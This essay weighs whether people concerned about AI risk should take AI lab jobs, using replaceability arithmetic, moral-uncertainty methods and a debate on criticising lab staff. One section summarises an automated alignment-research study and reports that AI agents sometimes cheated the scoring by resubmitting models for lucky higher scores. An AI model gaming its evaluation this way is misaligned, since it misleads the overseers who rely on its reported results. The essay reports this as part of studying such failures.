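While preparing its guide to lab jobs, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that advance capabilities. It chose people whom it considered well informed and knew had differing views. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives their replies in full.

They disagreed a lot. One thought the main effect of capabilities work was to hasten the destruction of everything, and that this outweighed any insight or influence a person might gain. Another thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities, because a single engineer's effect is usually small and easily outweighed. A third would encourage people early in their careers to learn at a lab, but would steer them away from fundraising or publicity jobs, which speed up capabilities a great deal and teach little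 that safety work needs. A fourth favoured taking a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if the role was very senior.

One of the eleven respondents estimated that a newcomer adds only 1/6,000 to capabilities work, much less than the safety gains from what she learns. The 6,000 includes many conference authors who weren't building frontier models, and the estimate gives everyone equal weight. Another respondent said that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. If the best 60 of the 6,000 do half the work, each of them contributes 1/120 of the total, fifty times the average, and they are the people a lab most wants to hire.

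A small share of something enormous can also be large. If 6,000 people produce a year's progress, one person's share is about 88 minutes. Suppose that having a year less to prepare raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, an invented figure. With eight billion people alive, one recruit's 88 minutes would then cause about 13,000 deaths in expectation. The same multiplication applies to a safety researcher's small contribution, and her share of her field's progress is probably larger because the field is much smaller. The expert may therefore be right that the benefits are greater, but the fraction 1/6,000 isn't evidence for that.

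The estimate also leaves out how a person's work influences what others do. One respondent pointed out that capabilities work can encourage others to invest more in training large models. Another, who was fairly relaxed about capabilities jobs at the largest labs, made an exception for someone who has a brilliant idea that would bring AGI (AI that can do most things people can) six months closer. This respondent thought that telling her employer would probably do net harm, but that she could decide whether to reveal it. Withholding the idea would be a lot to ask of her, because her job is to have such ideas.

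### A careful recruit and the runner-up

This example uses invented numbers to separate the size of a recruit's effect from the question of who would replace her. Suppose a lab has one opening on a safety team. A careful recruit would spend 80% of her effort on work that reduces risk and 20% on work that accelerates AI. The runner-up would split his effort 60/40. Let *b* be the good one person does by working full-time on reducing risk, and *h* the harm one person does by working full-time on acceleration.

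If she joins, she does 0.8b of good and 0.2h of harm. If she refuses and the seat stays empty, nobody does either, so joining helps only if 0.8b is greater than 0.2h, which means h is below 4b. If the runner-up would certainly take the seat instead, her joining adds 0.2b of good and prevents 0.2h of harm, so it helps however large h is.

Usually she can't be sure. If *p* is the probability that he takes the seat, she subtracts *p* times his effect from her own:

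0.8b − 0.2h − p(0.6b − 0.4h) = b(0.8 − 0.6p) + h(0.4p − 0.2)

| Chance that the runner-up takes the seat | Joining helps if |
|---|---|
| 0 | h is below 4b |
| 25% | h is below 6.5b |
| 40% | h is below 14b |
| 50% or more | always |

She would do half as much accelerating work as he would, so the result changes at a 50% chance that he would otherwise take the seat. At that point, the harm she does equals the harm she can expect to prevent, leaving only the good she does.

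This defence of joining depends on the runner-up being less careful. If he would also split his effort 80/20, the gain becomes (1 − p)(0.8b − 0.2h). A higher *p* moves that number closer to zero but never turns it from negative to positive. Replaceability alone can therefore make a harmful job less harmful, but it can't make it good, and it shrinks the benefit of a good job by the same proportion. A recruit who claims to prevent harm by taking the job needs evidence about the person she would displace. The older chemist had such evidence about George's keen rival, but most candidates never learn who came second.

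### What the sum leaves out

If the recruit refused the job, she would do something else. Suppose *h* equals *b* and the runner-up is certain to take it, so that joining gains 0.4*b*. If she could do 0.5*b* of good at a nonprofit or a government institute, she should go there instead.

The runner-up would do something else too. If he researches AI safety at a university, she has done extra good by joining. But he might go to a rival lab and train larger models. Suppose *h* is 8b, so that keeping him out of the job gains 1.8b. If half of his effort at the rival lab goes into acceleration that would not otherwise have happened, he does 4b of harm there, and her joining makes things worse by 2.2b. To finish the calculation, she would have to follow Todd's chain to the next person, and the one after that.

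The recruit may also be more able than the runner-up, which is presumably why the lab chose her. If she gets twice as much done as he would, she does the same amount of accelerating work, even though it is a smaller part of her job, so joining still helps whatever *h* is. If she gets three times as much done, she does 2.4*b* of good and 0.6*h* of harm, which is 1.8*b* more good and 0.2*h* more harm than he would do. Joining then helps only if *h* is below 9*b*.

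### Capabilities jobs

For a job in model training, the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway requires replacement to be almost certain. Suppose a careful engineer would spend 5% of her effort on reducing risk, perhaps by insisting on better tests, and the rest on acceleration, while the runner-up would spend all of his on acceleration. Let *b* be the benefit of an engineer's full effort on reducing risk, *h* the harm of full effort on acceleration, and *p* the chance that the runner-up takes the job if she declines. The gain from her joining is then 0.05*b* + *h*(*p* − 0.95). If *p* is 80%, joining helps only if *h* is less than a third of *b*. If *p* is at least 95%, joining helps however large *h* is.

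Even certainty isn't enough if she is slightly better at the job. If she gets 10% more done than he would, she adds 0.055*b* of good and 0.045*h* of harm, so joining helps only if *h* is below about 1.2*b*. Labs pay very high salaries for people who are better than the next candidate, so a capabilities researcher can't easily claim that she makes no difference to progress. Sales jobs make up almost a third of the openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and someone in one of them can more plausibly claim to be replaceable, although 80,000 Hours' point about job offers applies to her too.

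None of this includes what she might do later with the skills she learns. That benefit could be large, but it comes only if she leaves the lab, while the harm starts in her first month.

### An adviser who sends many people

An adviser can't assume that a recommendation makes little difference just because each recruit is replaceable. Suppose a job board lists a post in model training and ten of its readers apply. If any one of them withdrew, the lab would hire one of the other nine, who are about as good. But without the listing, none of the ten would have applied, and the lab would have hired an outsider or nobody. If it would have hired an outsider, and the reader it hired is 10% more productive, the adviser has done 0.1h of harm, where h is the harm the outsider would have done in the post.

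The same reasoning can make a recommendation of safety jobs look better. Suppose each reader would split their effort 80/20, the best outsider would split theirs 60/40, and *h* is 2b. A reader who takes the job instead of an equally good reader adds nothing, but the adviser adds 0.6b because the advice replaced an outsider with a reader. Readers are wrong to conclude from their own replaceability that the advice doesn't matter, and advisers are wrong to use readers' replaceability to excuse a bad listing.

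An adviser also can't assume that a lab is too big for one more applicant to matter. 80,000 Hours explained in 2014 that if one extra worker doesn't affect a market but a thousand do, each of the thousand has on average a thousandth of the total effect. An adviser who sends all thousand has the whole effect. The expert behind the 1/6,000 estimate seems to have accepted something like this, since they said the argument didn't apply to big actors such as major labs and funders. An organisation that influences much of the supply of safety-minded engineers is more like a funder than an individual engineer.

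The effects that the calculation omits also grow with the number of recruits. One researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a lab may be easy to replace, but if an adviser persuades fifty to leave, the nonprofits will probably have to hire less able people or do less.

### When the runner-up is an AI system

This section has so far assumed that the runner-up is a person. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents can do some alignment research better and more cheaply than people. Two of the three work in Anthropic's research programmes, and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

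They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to attempts to bypass their restrictions. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and looked at the score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect one the method closed. It was averaged across several tests in a way that made the whole score zero if there was no improvement on even one test.

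For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips that trained the models, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

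Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the humans. The agents could learn from each failure and submit the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans never saw how their ideas performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a researcher who had seen that result would surely have changed something. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

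Another experiment is more worrying for a researcher who hopes to contribute ideas. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups depended on earlier human research, since they had read the same literature and mostly improved on published methods. But for a failure that people already know how to measure, one more person suggesting what to try next may add very little.

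Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but Anthropic's full report shows that the models became worse at following precise instructions on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points out of 100 on five of them. The check missed this because it could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The main experiments used models far smaller than those the labs sell, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive heavy further training. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

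Progress on many important alignment problems can't be measured by a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on these problems could go wrong even if the AI agents doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. The results might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither the agents nor the people checking the work notice, and a lab could then become confident in a system that isn't safe.

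In the earlier calculation, *b* has probably fallen for a recruit who would spend her time proposing fixes for well-measured failures, because the lab can get such proposals from agents. It may have risen for one who can design a good test for a failure that nobody can yet measure, because agents would then direct hundreds of attempts at the right problem. It may also have risen for someone who can find mistakes in convincing results. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

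Automation also affects where she should work. Most of the study used freely available models and one chip per attempt, and Anthropic has released the software, so a university researcher could do much the same. But one experiment needed an unfinished frontier model. In it, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours looking for training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work can replace Anthropic's usual alignment training. To check whether it can, a researcher would have to work at the lab or get unusual access from outside.

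She would also have to consider what else her work speeds up. Chen and colleagues worry that AI agents will improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, because capabilities experiments usually give clearer and quicker feedback, while some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. A recruit who makes the agents better at research in general could therefore increase *h* by more than *b*, even if she works on an alignment team.

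## How much weight the purity objection deserves

An engineer who has estimated as well as she can how much difference she would make at a lab may still be told not to take the job. The objection could be that she would make things worse, share in a wrong, betray or corrupt her character, lend the lab her good name, or break a rule worth keeping. Defenders of lab jobs sometimes call all five objections "purity". She can answer some of them with evidence, but she can answer others only by settling an ethical question.

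### Five objections under one name

The claim that she will make things worse is a prediction, and evidence about the job could refute it. The claim already compares the job's harm with its good, so the good shouldn't be weighed against it again. She should still be suspicious of her own estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists harms that people tend to leave out, such as burnout, damage to their friends' reputations, and making the job look acceptable to others who won't use it to do good. 80,000 Hours adds that a job whose benefits look unusually large is probably less good than it looks. If she compares ten jobs and each of her guesses is off by a random amount, the top job probably ranks first partly because she overestimated it.

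The claim that she will share in a wrong is about her participation. She could answer it by showing that the lab isn't doing wrong, or that her work contributes too little to make her complicit, but not just by pointing out that the lab would manage without her. On most theories of complicity, a large enough good can justify taking part, though on some, part of the wrong remains.

Betraying her character is different from corrupting it. She betrays it if she gives up a commitment that matters deeply to her. She could answer that charge if she found that she really cares about preventing a catastrophe, which the job would help her do. If enough lives were at stake, most people would think she should act against the commitment anyway. The claim that the job would corrupt her is a prediction about who she will be in five years, and her savings, her friends outside the company and how she has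 behaved under pressure are all evidence about it. Good results can in principle make up for a slightly worse character, but an employee whose judgment has deteriorated is less likely to produce them.

The objection that she lends the company her name concerns what other people come to believe. A clear public statement therefore answers much of it, and a valuable job can outweigh the rest. This does not hold if she knows that people are relying on a false impression of the company and lets them, because then she is also being dishonest.

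That leaves the rule, for example that nobody should work for a company that endangers everyone. One defence of such rules is that people judge their own exceptions badly, particularly when offered a large salary. Another is that the effects of everyone following a rule may be easier to predict than the effects of one person's choice, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses. The best response to such a rule is to propose a better one. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that general rules with common exceptions are useful because they let people work out where their own case fits. Others could easily check whether someone qualified for an exception for security jobs, but an exception for anyone who expects to do a lot of good would defeat the rule's purpose,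 which is to stop people from relying on such expectations.

The strict purity objection holds that taking part is wrong whatever difference one makes. It applies only to objections based on sharing in a wrong, betraying a commitment, or following a rule for its own sake. The other objections depend on effects, so a defender of recommending these jobs who dismisses them as squeamishness hasn't answered them.

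### 80,000 Hours' test for harmful jobs

In an article first published in June 2017, 80,000 Hours advises people, by default, not to take any job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. The article compares taking such a job to killing one person to give his organs to five others. But 80,000 Hours also rejects "do no harm" as a rule for choosing careers, because every career does some harm. A doctor, for example, will eventually make a mistake, and it may kill someone.

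The test has three steps:

1. Add up the job's benefits and harms, including the hidden ones. If the harms are larger, refuse.
2. Ask whether you are highly confident that the counterfactual benefits are 100 times larger than the harms. If so, they plausibly outweigh other moral objections.
3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times larger, ask whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether the people you make worse off haven't consented, whether anyone is exploiting anyone else, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it's probably best to refuse.

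The figure of 100 is 80,000 Hours' rough impression of what many philosophers would accept. The organisation suggests that people with more consequentialist views might settle for 10, and those with more deontological views might want over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, it thinks a much smaller ratio, perhaps between two and five, is likely to be enough.

80,000 Hours applied the test to someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to charity. It estimated that each dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does as much good as $80 given to random Americans, so the donations do as much good as giving those Americans $4 million. It put the job's harm at about $70,000. The benefits are about 57 times larger, but 80,000 Hours didn't think this was clearly enough, and went on to ask whether the particular job involved deceiving or exploiting anyone.

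Lab jobs rarely do 100 times as much good as harm. The high stakes of extinction don't raise the ratio, because they make both sides larger: the good is a lower chance of extinction, and the harm is a higher one. A recruit who splits her effort 80/20 between reducing risk and speeding up AI does only four times as much good as harm, if an hour of each matters equally. To reach 100, she would have to spend only about 1% of her effort speeding up AI. Some security engineers might manage that, but most alignment researchers probably couldn't.

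Whether most safety roles are acceptable therefore depends on the questions in the third step, where 80,000 Hours' guidance conflicts. A lab employee doesn't harm anyone as a means, since the company can succeed without people dying, so a ratio of four could be enough. But the people at risk never consented, which suggests that she should refuse the job.

One way to resolve this is to ask whether she makes anyone worse off. If her job lowers everyone's chance of dying, it improves each person's prospects, and they have little to refuse consent to. Some philosophers who judge actions by what people could reasonably reject would accept this reasoning. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, look at how people actually fare instead of their prospects beforehand. They might say that people who died in a disaster her work had hastened could still complain. If her job raises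 the overall danger, both groups have reason to object, and she would already have failed the first step.

80,000 Hours also considers people who enter a harmful industry to improve it, such as someone who works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. It thinks this is more acceptable in a position that doesn't directly harm the animals, and advises anyone considering it to consult people with an outside perspective. At a lab, a similar distinction would favour testing a dangerous model over training it. Even in an acceptable job, 80,000 Hours would rule out certain acts, including covering up unethical behaviour by someone who does important work. That restriction could matter a great deal to a researcher who believes her lab's safety team is indispensable.

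### Deciding between moral views

The test doesn't tell an engineer how much taking part in a wrong should matter if the results are good. She will probably have to answer the job offer before she settles that question, and professional philosophers haven't settled it either. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, while the rest gave some other answer.

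If she simply acts on the view she finds most plausible, she ignores how bad her choice could be if that view is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Moral uncertainty* illustrates this with a diner choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which he would enjoy equally. He thinks there is a 55% chance that animal welfare doesn't matter and a 45% chance that it does, in which case eating the foie gras is deeply wrong. The likelier view gives him no reason to prefer either dish, but the risotto is clearly the better choice because he gives up nothing by ordering it and avoids a large chance of doing something terrible.

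A popular alternative is to multiply the value of an option on each moral view by one's credence in that view (how confident one is that it is right) and add up the results. Suppose the engineer counts staying in her present job as zero. On the results view, where only consequences matter, the lab job is worth +3. On the participation view, where taking part in a wrong also matters, it is worth −8. If *c* is her credence in the participation view, the expected value of the job is

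3(1 − c) − 8c = 3 − 11c

which is positive only while *c* is below 3/11, or about 27%.

| Credence in the participation view | Expected value of the job | If she weighs both views | If she follows the likelier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.9 | Accept | Accept |
| 20% | +0.8 | Accept | Accept |
| 40% | −1.4 | Refuse | Accept |
| 60% | −3.6 | Refuse | Refuse |

At 40%, she should refuse the job even though she thinks it is probably fine. She might also have a better alternative than her present job. Suppose she could work at a nonprofit that isn't taking part in anything wrong, and that this work is worth +2 on both views. The lab job is then better only if 3 − 11c is greater than 2, which means *c* is below 1/11, or about 9%. So she should choose the nonprofit even if she thinks the objection is only 15% likely to be right. The purity objection therefore matters most to people with a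 good offer elsewhere, even if they don't put much credence in it.

Some philosophers think this approach is mistaken. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person should do what morality actually requires, however unsure she is about it. If what she should do depended on her moral beliefs, people who did terrible things while sincerely believing them right would be blameless, and Harman thinks they aren't. That is a good reason not to excuse a lab employee just because she sincerely believed taking part didn't matter. But it doesn't help a candidate who wants to know what to do while she is still unsure which view is true.

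MacAskill's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) accepts that moral uncertainty has wide implications, but denies that it leads straightforwardly to particular conclusions, partly because moral questions affect one another. In the example, refusing the job was worth zero on both views. Someone who also thinks it might be seriously wrong to stand by while people are in danger should give refusal a negative value on that view. That would make the lab job look better, so moral caution can also count against refusing.

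### Can she compare the two views?

The 27% figure depends on measuring both views in the same units. If the engineer multiplied every value on the results view by ten, the job would be worth +30 on that view, and she should accept it unless her credence in the participation view reached 79%. Nothing about the job would have changed. Some philosophers think no such calculation can work, because there is no fact about how a unit of value on one moral theory compares with a unit on another.

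The two views are easier to compare when they overlap. People who object to taking part in a wrong usually agree that preventing deaths is good. If both views count the job's results as +3, then a total of −8 on the participation view means that taking part carries a penalty of 11. The engineer can estimate that penalty by asking how much good the job would have to do for her to accept it even if she were certain that she was sharing in a wrong. She should then take the job only if it does more good than the penalty multiplied by her credence in the participation view. With a credence of 20% and a penalty of 11, the job has to do more than 2.2 units of good. On this approach, the purity objection raises the amount of good a job has to do, but doesn't forbid taking it.

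She may be unable to name such an amount and able to say only that accepting is worse than refusing. For views that rank options without measuring the gaps between them, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which each option scores points according to its place in a ranking. Each moral view is treated as a voter, with votes in proportion to her credence in it. If both views only rank the options and she has just two options, the lab job wins as long as her credence in the participation view is below a half. Suppose the nonprofit is added, and the results view ranks the lab first, the nonprofit second and her present job third, while the participation view ranks the nonprofit first and the lab last. The lab then wins only if her credence in the participation view is below a third.

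### What if taking part is absolutely wrong?

A person may believe that no amount of good could justify taking part. If she therefore assigns taking part a value of minus infinity, even a one-in-a-million credence in an absolute prohibition makes the job's expected value infinitely bad, whatever else she believes. This can't be a sensible way to decide, because she presumably also has a tiny credence that refusing is absolutely wrong, which would make refusing infinitely bad too.

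MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that tiny chances of infinite value cause the same problem in ordinary decisions about uncertain facts, so a solution there will probably work here too. They also suggest treating an absolute prohibition as a mere ranking and applying the Borda rule. Another suggestion is to change how the theories' values are compared. Their example is Doug, who could save lives by telling a lie and has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong. If he assumes that absolutists and utilitarians value saving a life equally, the lie is infinitely bad by comparison. But he could instead assume that they agree about how much lying matters, in which case saving lives matters infinitely more to utilitarians than to absolutists. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find the first assumption more natural, but even a small credence in the second makes lying the better choice.

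Absolute prohibitions also run into difficulties when someone is certain the prohibition is right but unsure whether her act would break it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him is right if he is trying to kill the people below, but absolutely wrong if he doesn't know he is about to cause an avalanche. A marksman can't tell which is true, so he decides to shoot only if his chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%.

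If each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, the marksman may shoot either one. But if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or nearly 12%, so he may not shoot both. He can avoid this result by firing twice and judging each shot separately, but he still may not kill both with a single bullet, and it is hard to see why the number of bullets should matter.

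In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers the absolutist's other options. If she forbids any act with the slightest chance of being wrong in this way, she forbids almost everything, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten. If she forbids only acts that are certain to be wrong, her prohibition almost never applies. If she chooses a threshold in between, she faces the problem of the skiers.

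The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal for saving the threshold, which is to limit the risk of wronging each person instead of adding up the risks to everyone. The marksman may then shoot both skiers. But Huemer objects that this would let someone expose a huge number of people to risks just under the limit, even if it was almost certain that at least one of them would suffer.

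In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues for a threshold of one half in the simplest cases. His example is a man who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. If he did promise, painting is the best thing he could do and going to the game is the worst. If he didn't, going to the game is somewhat better than painting. Once the chance that he promised reaches a half, then for any level of goodness, painting is at least as likely to reach it as going to the game, so he has no good reason to prefer the game. Tarsney admits that his solution to the problem of the skiers is intuitively imperfect.

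Someone considering a lab job needs evidence even if she holds an absolute rule against taking part in wrongdoing, because she is never certain that the company is doing wrong or that her work contributes to it. If she refused every job with some chance of helping to build dangerous AI, she would also have to avoid chip companies and universities that train the labs' future staff. So she needs to decide how likely the wrong has to be before she refuses. If she is 90% sure that she would be helping to commit a terrible wrong, and thinks that is never permissible, she should refuse. If she puts the chance at 5%, she shouldn't refuse merely because the rule is absolute.

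### Four people

The table applies the earlier calculation, with invented values, to jobs that contribute to a lab's products to different degrees. The work in the three safety roles is equally good, so they differ only in how wrong it is to take part.

| Job | Value on the results view | Value on the participation view | Accept only if credence in the participation view is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | +3 | −1 | Below 75% |
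| Alignment researcher who tests finished models | +3 | −3 | Below 50% |
| Alignment researcher who trains models for release | +3 | −8 | Below 27% |
| Salesperson | −1 | −8 | Never acceptable |

The purity objection should rarely stop the security engineer. She contributes little to what critics consider wrong, outsiders are unlikely to treat her presence as a sign that the company is careful, and most sensible rules about lab work would exempt her. The main exception is if she has a deep commitment against working for such a company at all. Friends can ask her what the commitment is for, but if she thinks about it and still holds it, she has a good reason to work elsewhere.

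The alignment researcher has to find out which of the two roles in the table she would have, and how easily the company could move her from one to the other. If she would test finished models, the objection means she should accept only if the job would do a fair amount of good. If she would turn raw models into products, she needs a much stronger case, and should usually choose an outside offer that is almost as good. She also has the most reason to worry that her name will give the company credibility, particularly if she is well known.

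On these numbers, the salesperson's job does harm even if only results matter, so the case against it hardly needs the purity objection. He might hope to outweigh the harm by giving money away, as in the finance example, but that example's numbers don't apply to him, because the harm there was a modest loss to the American economy and here it might be a higher chance of extinction. His best defence is that the lab makes the world safer by succeeding. If he has good reason to believe that, the job would be worth more on both views, and he might not be taking part in a wrong at all.

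An adviser shouldn't decide what to list using only her own credences, because her readers have to live with the choice and many of them disagree with her about ethics. If their credences in the participation view were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the security job would suit three-quarters of them, while the job training models for release would suit only about a quarter. She could list the security job with a warning about the company. For the alignment jobs, she would also need to describe how the work contributes to products, so that readers can apply their own views.

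The problem of the skiers is worse for her than for any candidate. If each job she lists has an independent 6% chance of drawing someone into a serious wrong, ten listings have a 46% chance of doing so at least once. If she refused to run a total risk above 10%, she could list only one job. Nobody could run a job board under that rule, or give much career advice. She does better to compare the expected good and harm of each listing, and then to ask whether she could defend the whole list as a policy.

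### What the sides still disagree about

Defenders and critics agree more than their language suggests. Most people on both sides distrust capabilities jobs, think companies can mislabel work as safety, and want candidates to look at the specific role. Few defenders think a good purpose excuses whatever an employee does at work. The two sides disagree mostly about safety roles, especially alignment research that also improves the product.

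They still disagree about whether that research makes a catastrophe less likely, and whether a company does wrong by building dangerous AI if others would build it anyway. Evidence could narrow both disagreements. For example, if independent researchers found that methods developed at labs kept working on much more capable models, critics who object to the research because of its effects would have to reconsider. The sides also disagree about whether taking part in a wrong matters when the results are good, which no experiment could show, and about whether a candidate should judge one job offer or choose a policy for everyone like her.

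### Should outsiders criticise or shun lab employees?

In March 2023, some effective altruists argued about whether to criticise people for working at AI labs, after one of them overheard somebody at a party jokingly accuse a friend of "selling out" by working at a large AI safety organisation that was also making AI more capable. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, accepted criticism of the organisations but opposed unsolicited criticism of their safety staff. Eevee's reasons were that outsiders usually don't know why somebody took a job, people respond badly to advice they didn't ask for, and nobody knows which approach to safety will work. Eevee also thought people trying in good faith to reduce the danger from AI should be kind to one another.

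Several of the replies rejected this reasoning. Larks agreed that criticising the safety staff was probably a mistake, because they were plausibly doing a lot of good, but found the general principle absurd. If an acquaintance planned to drive drunk, Larks would tell him not to, whether or not he had asked. Jeff Kaufman gave the example of someone who planned to make avian flu spread between mammals to prepare vaccines, and argued that surely a friend could try to talk him out of it. Another commenter, levin, said that people judge whether someone is acting in good faith partly by how they respond to criticism. If everyone had politely avoided asking FTX staff about their employer, it would have been harder to discover that something was wrong.

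These replies make a strong case for criticism. An employee who never hears that her friends think she is doing harm can't answer them or change course. Søren Elverlin described meeting a developer at Anthropic who put the chance of doom at 50%, worked on capabilities and, when asked, didn't seem to have thought much about safety. One conversation is weak evidence about a company, but that developer could clearly have benefited from more conversations like it.

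Eevee conceded in the discussion that it was fair to tell safety staff that their approach would fail or that they should move to another organisation, but considered it unacceptable to tell them that working for their employer meant they weren't serious about safety. This left less disagreement than the post's title suggests. Habryka still thought that employees might not have considered the obvious objections, because a company can attract idealistic people just by "slapping a safety label on a capabilities position". A friend can address both concerns by asking what the employee works on before judging her.

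Shunning goes further than criticism, because it withdraws friendship, invitations or standing in a community. Habryka said he would respect people less for working directly on the most advanced capabilities, and didn't want them to be in good standing among effective altruists unless they had a very good reason or contributed a great deal in some other way. But he was willing to trade with them and sometimes ask their advice, and he opposed pressuring anyone by implying a consensus.

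The case for this is that people care what their friends think. If a community claims that capabilities work could kill everyone but treats the people who do it as successful members, newcomers will conclude that the community doesn't mean what it says. Some will then take those jobs for the money and prestige without losing any standing. A loss of standing also affects people who would rationalize their way past an argument.

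However, people who worry about AI are a small part of the industry. An engineer they shun can easily find friends who admire her work, and may become less willing to listen to anyone who talks about the danger. Shunning also punishes people for a judgment that might be correct. Well-informed people disagree about whether the work of safety staff helps, so that risk is much greater for safety staff than for someone who believes her work is likely to cause a disaster and does it for the salary.

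Shunning also affects the most careful employees most, because they care most about the opinion of people who fear AI. Suppose 20 people on a lab's team of 100 are seriously worried about catastrophe. If shunning drives out half of them but only 5% of the others, 14 people leave, and the worried share of the team falls from 20% to about 12%. Losing staff might slow the lab down until it replaces them. But fewer of the remaining employees would object to a reckless experiment, and new recruits would join a team where worrying about catastrophe seemed more unusual.

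If critics shun safety staff as well, the most careful of those staff will probably leave first, so the critics are betting that safety staff do no good. A critic who thinks worried employees only make the lab look respectable may welcome those departures. Someone less sure of that could direct the pressure at people who haven't yet accepted a capabilities job, and talk frankly to those already inside.
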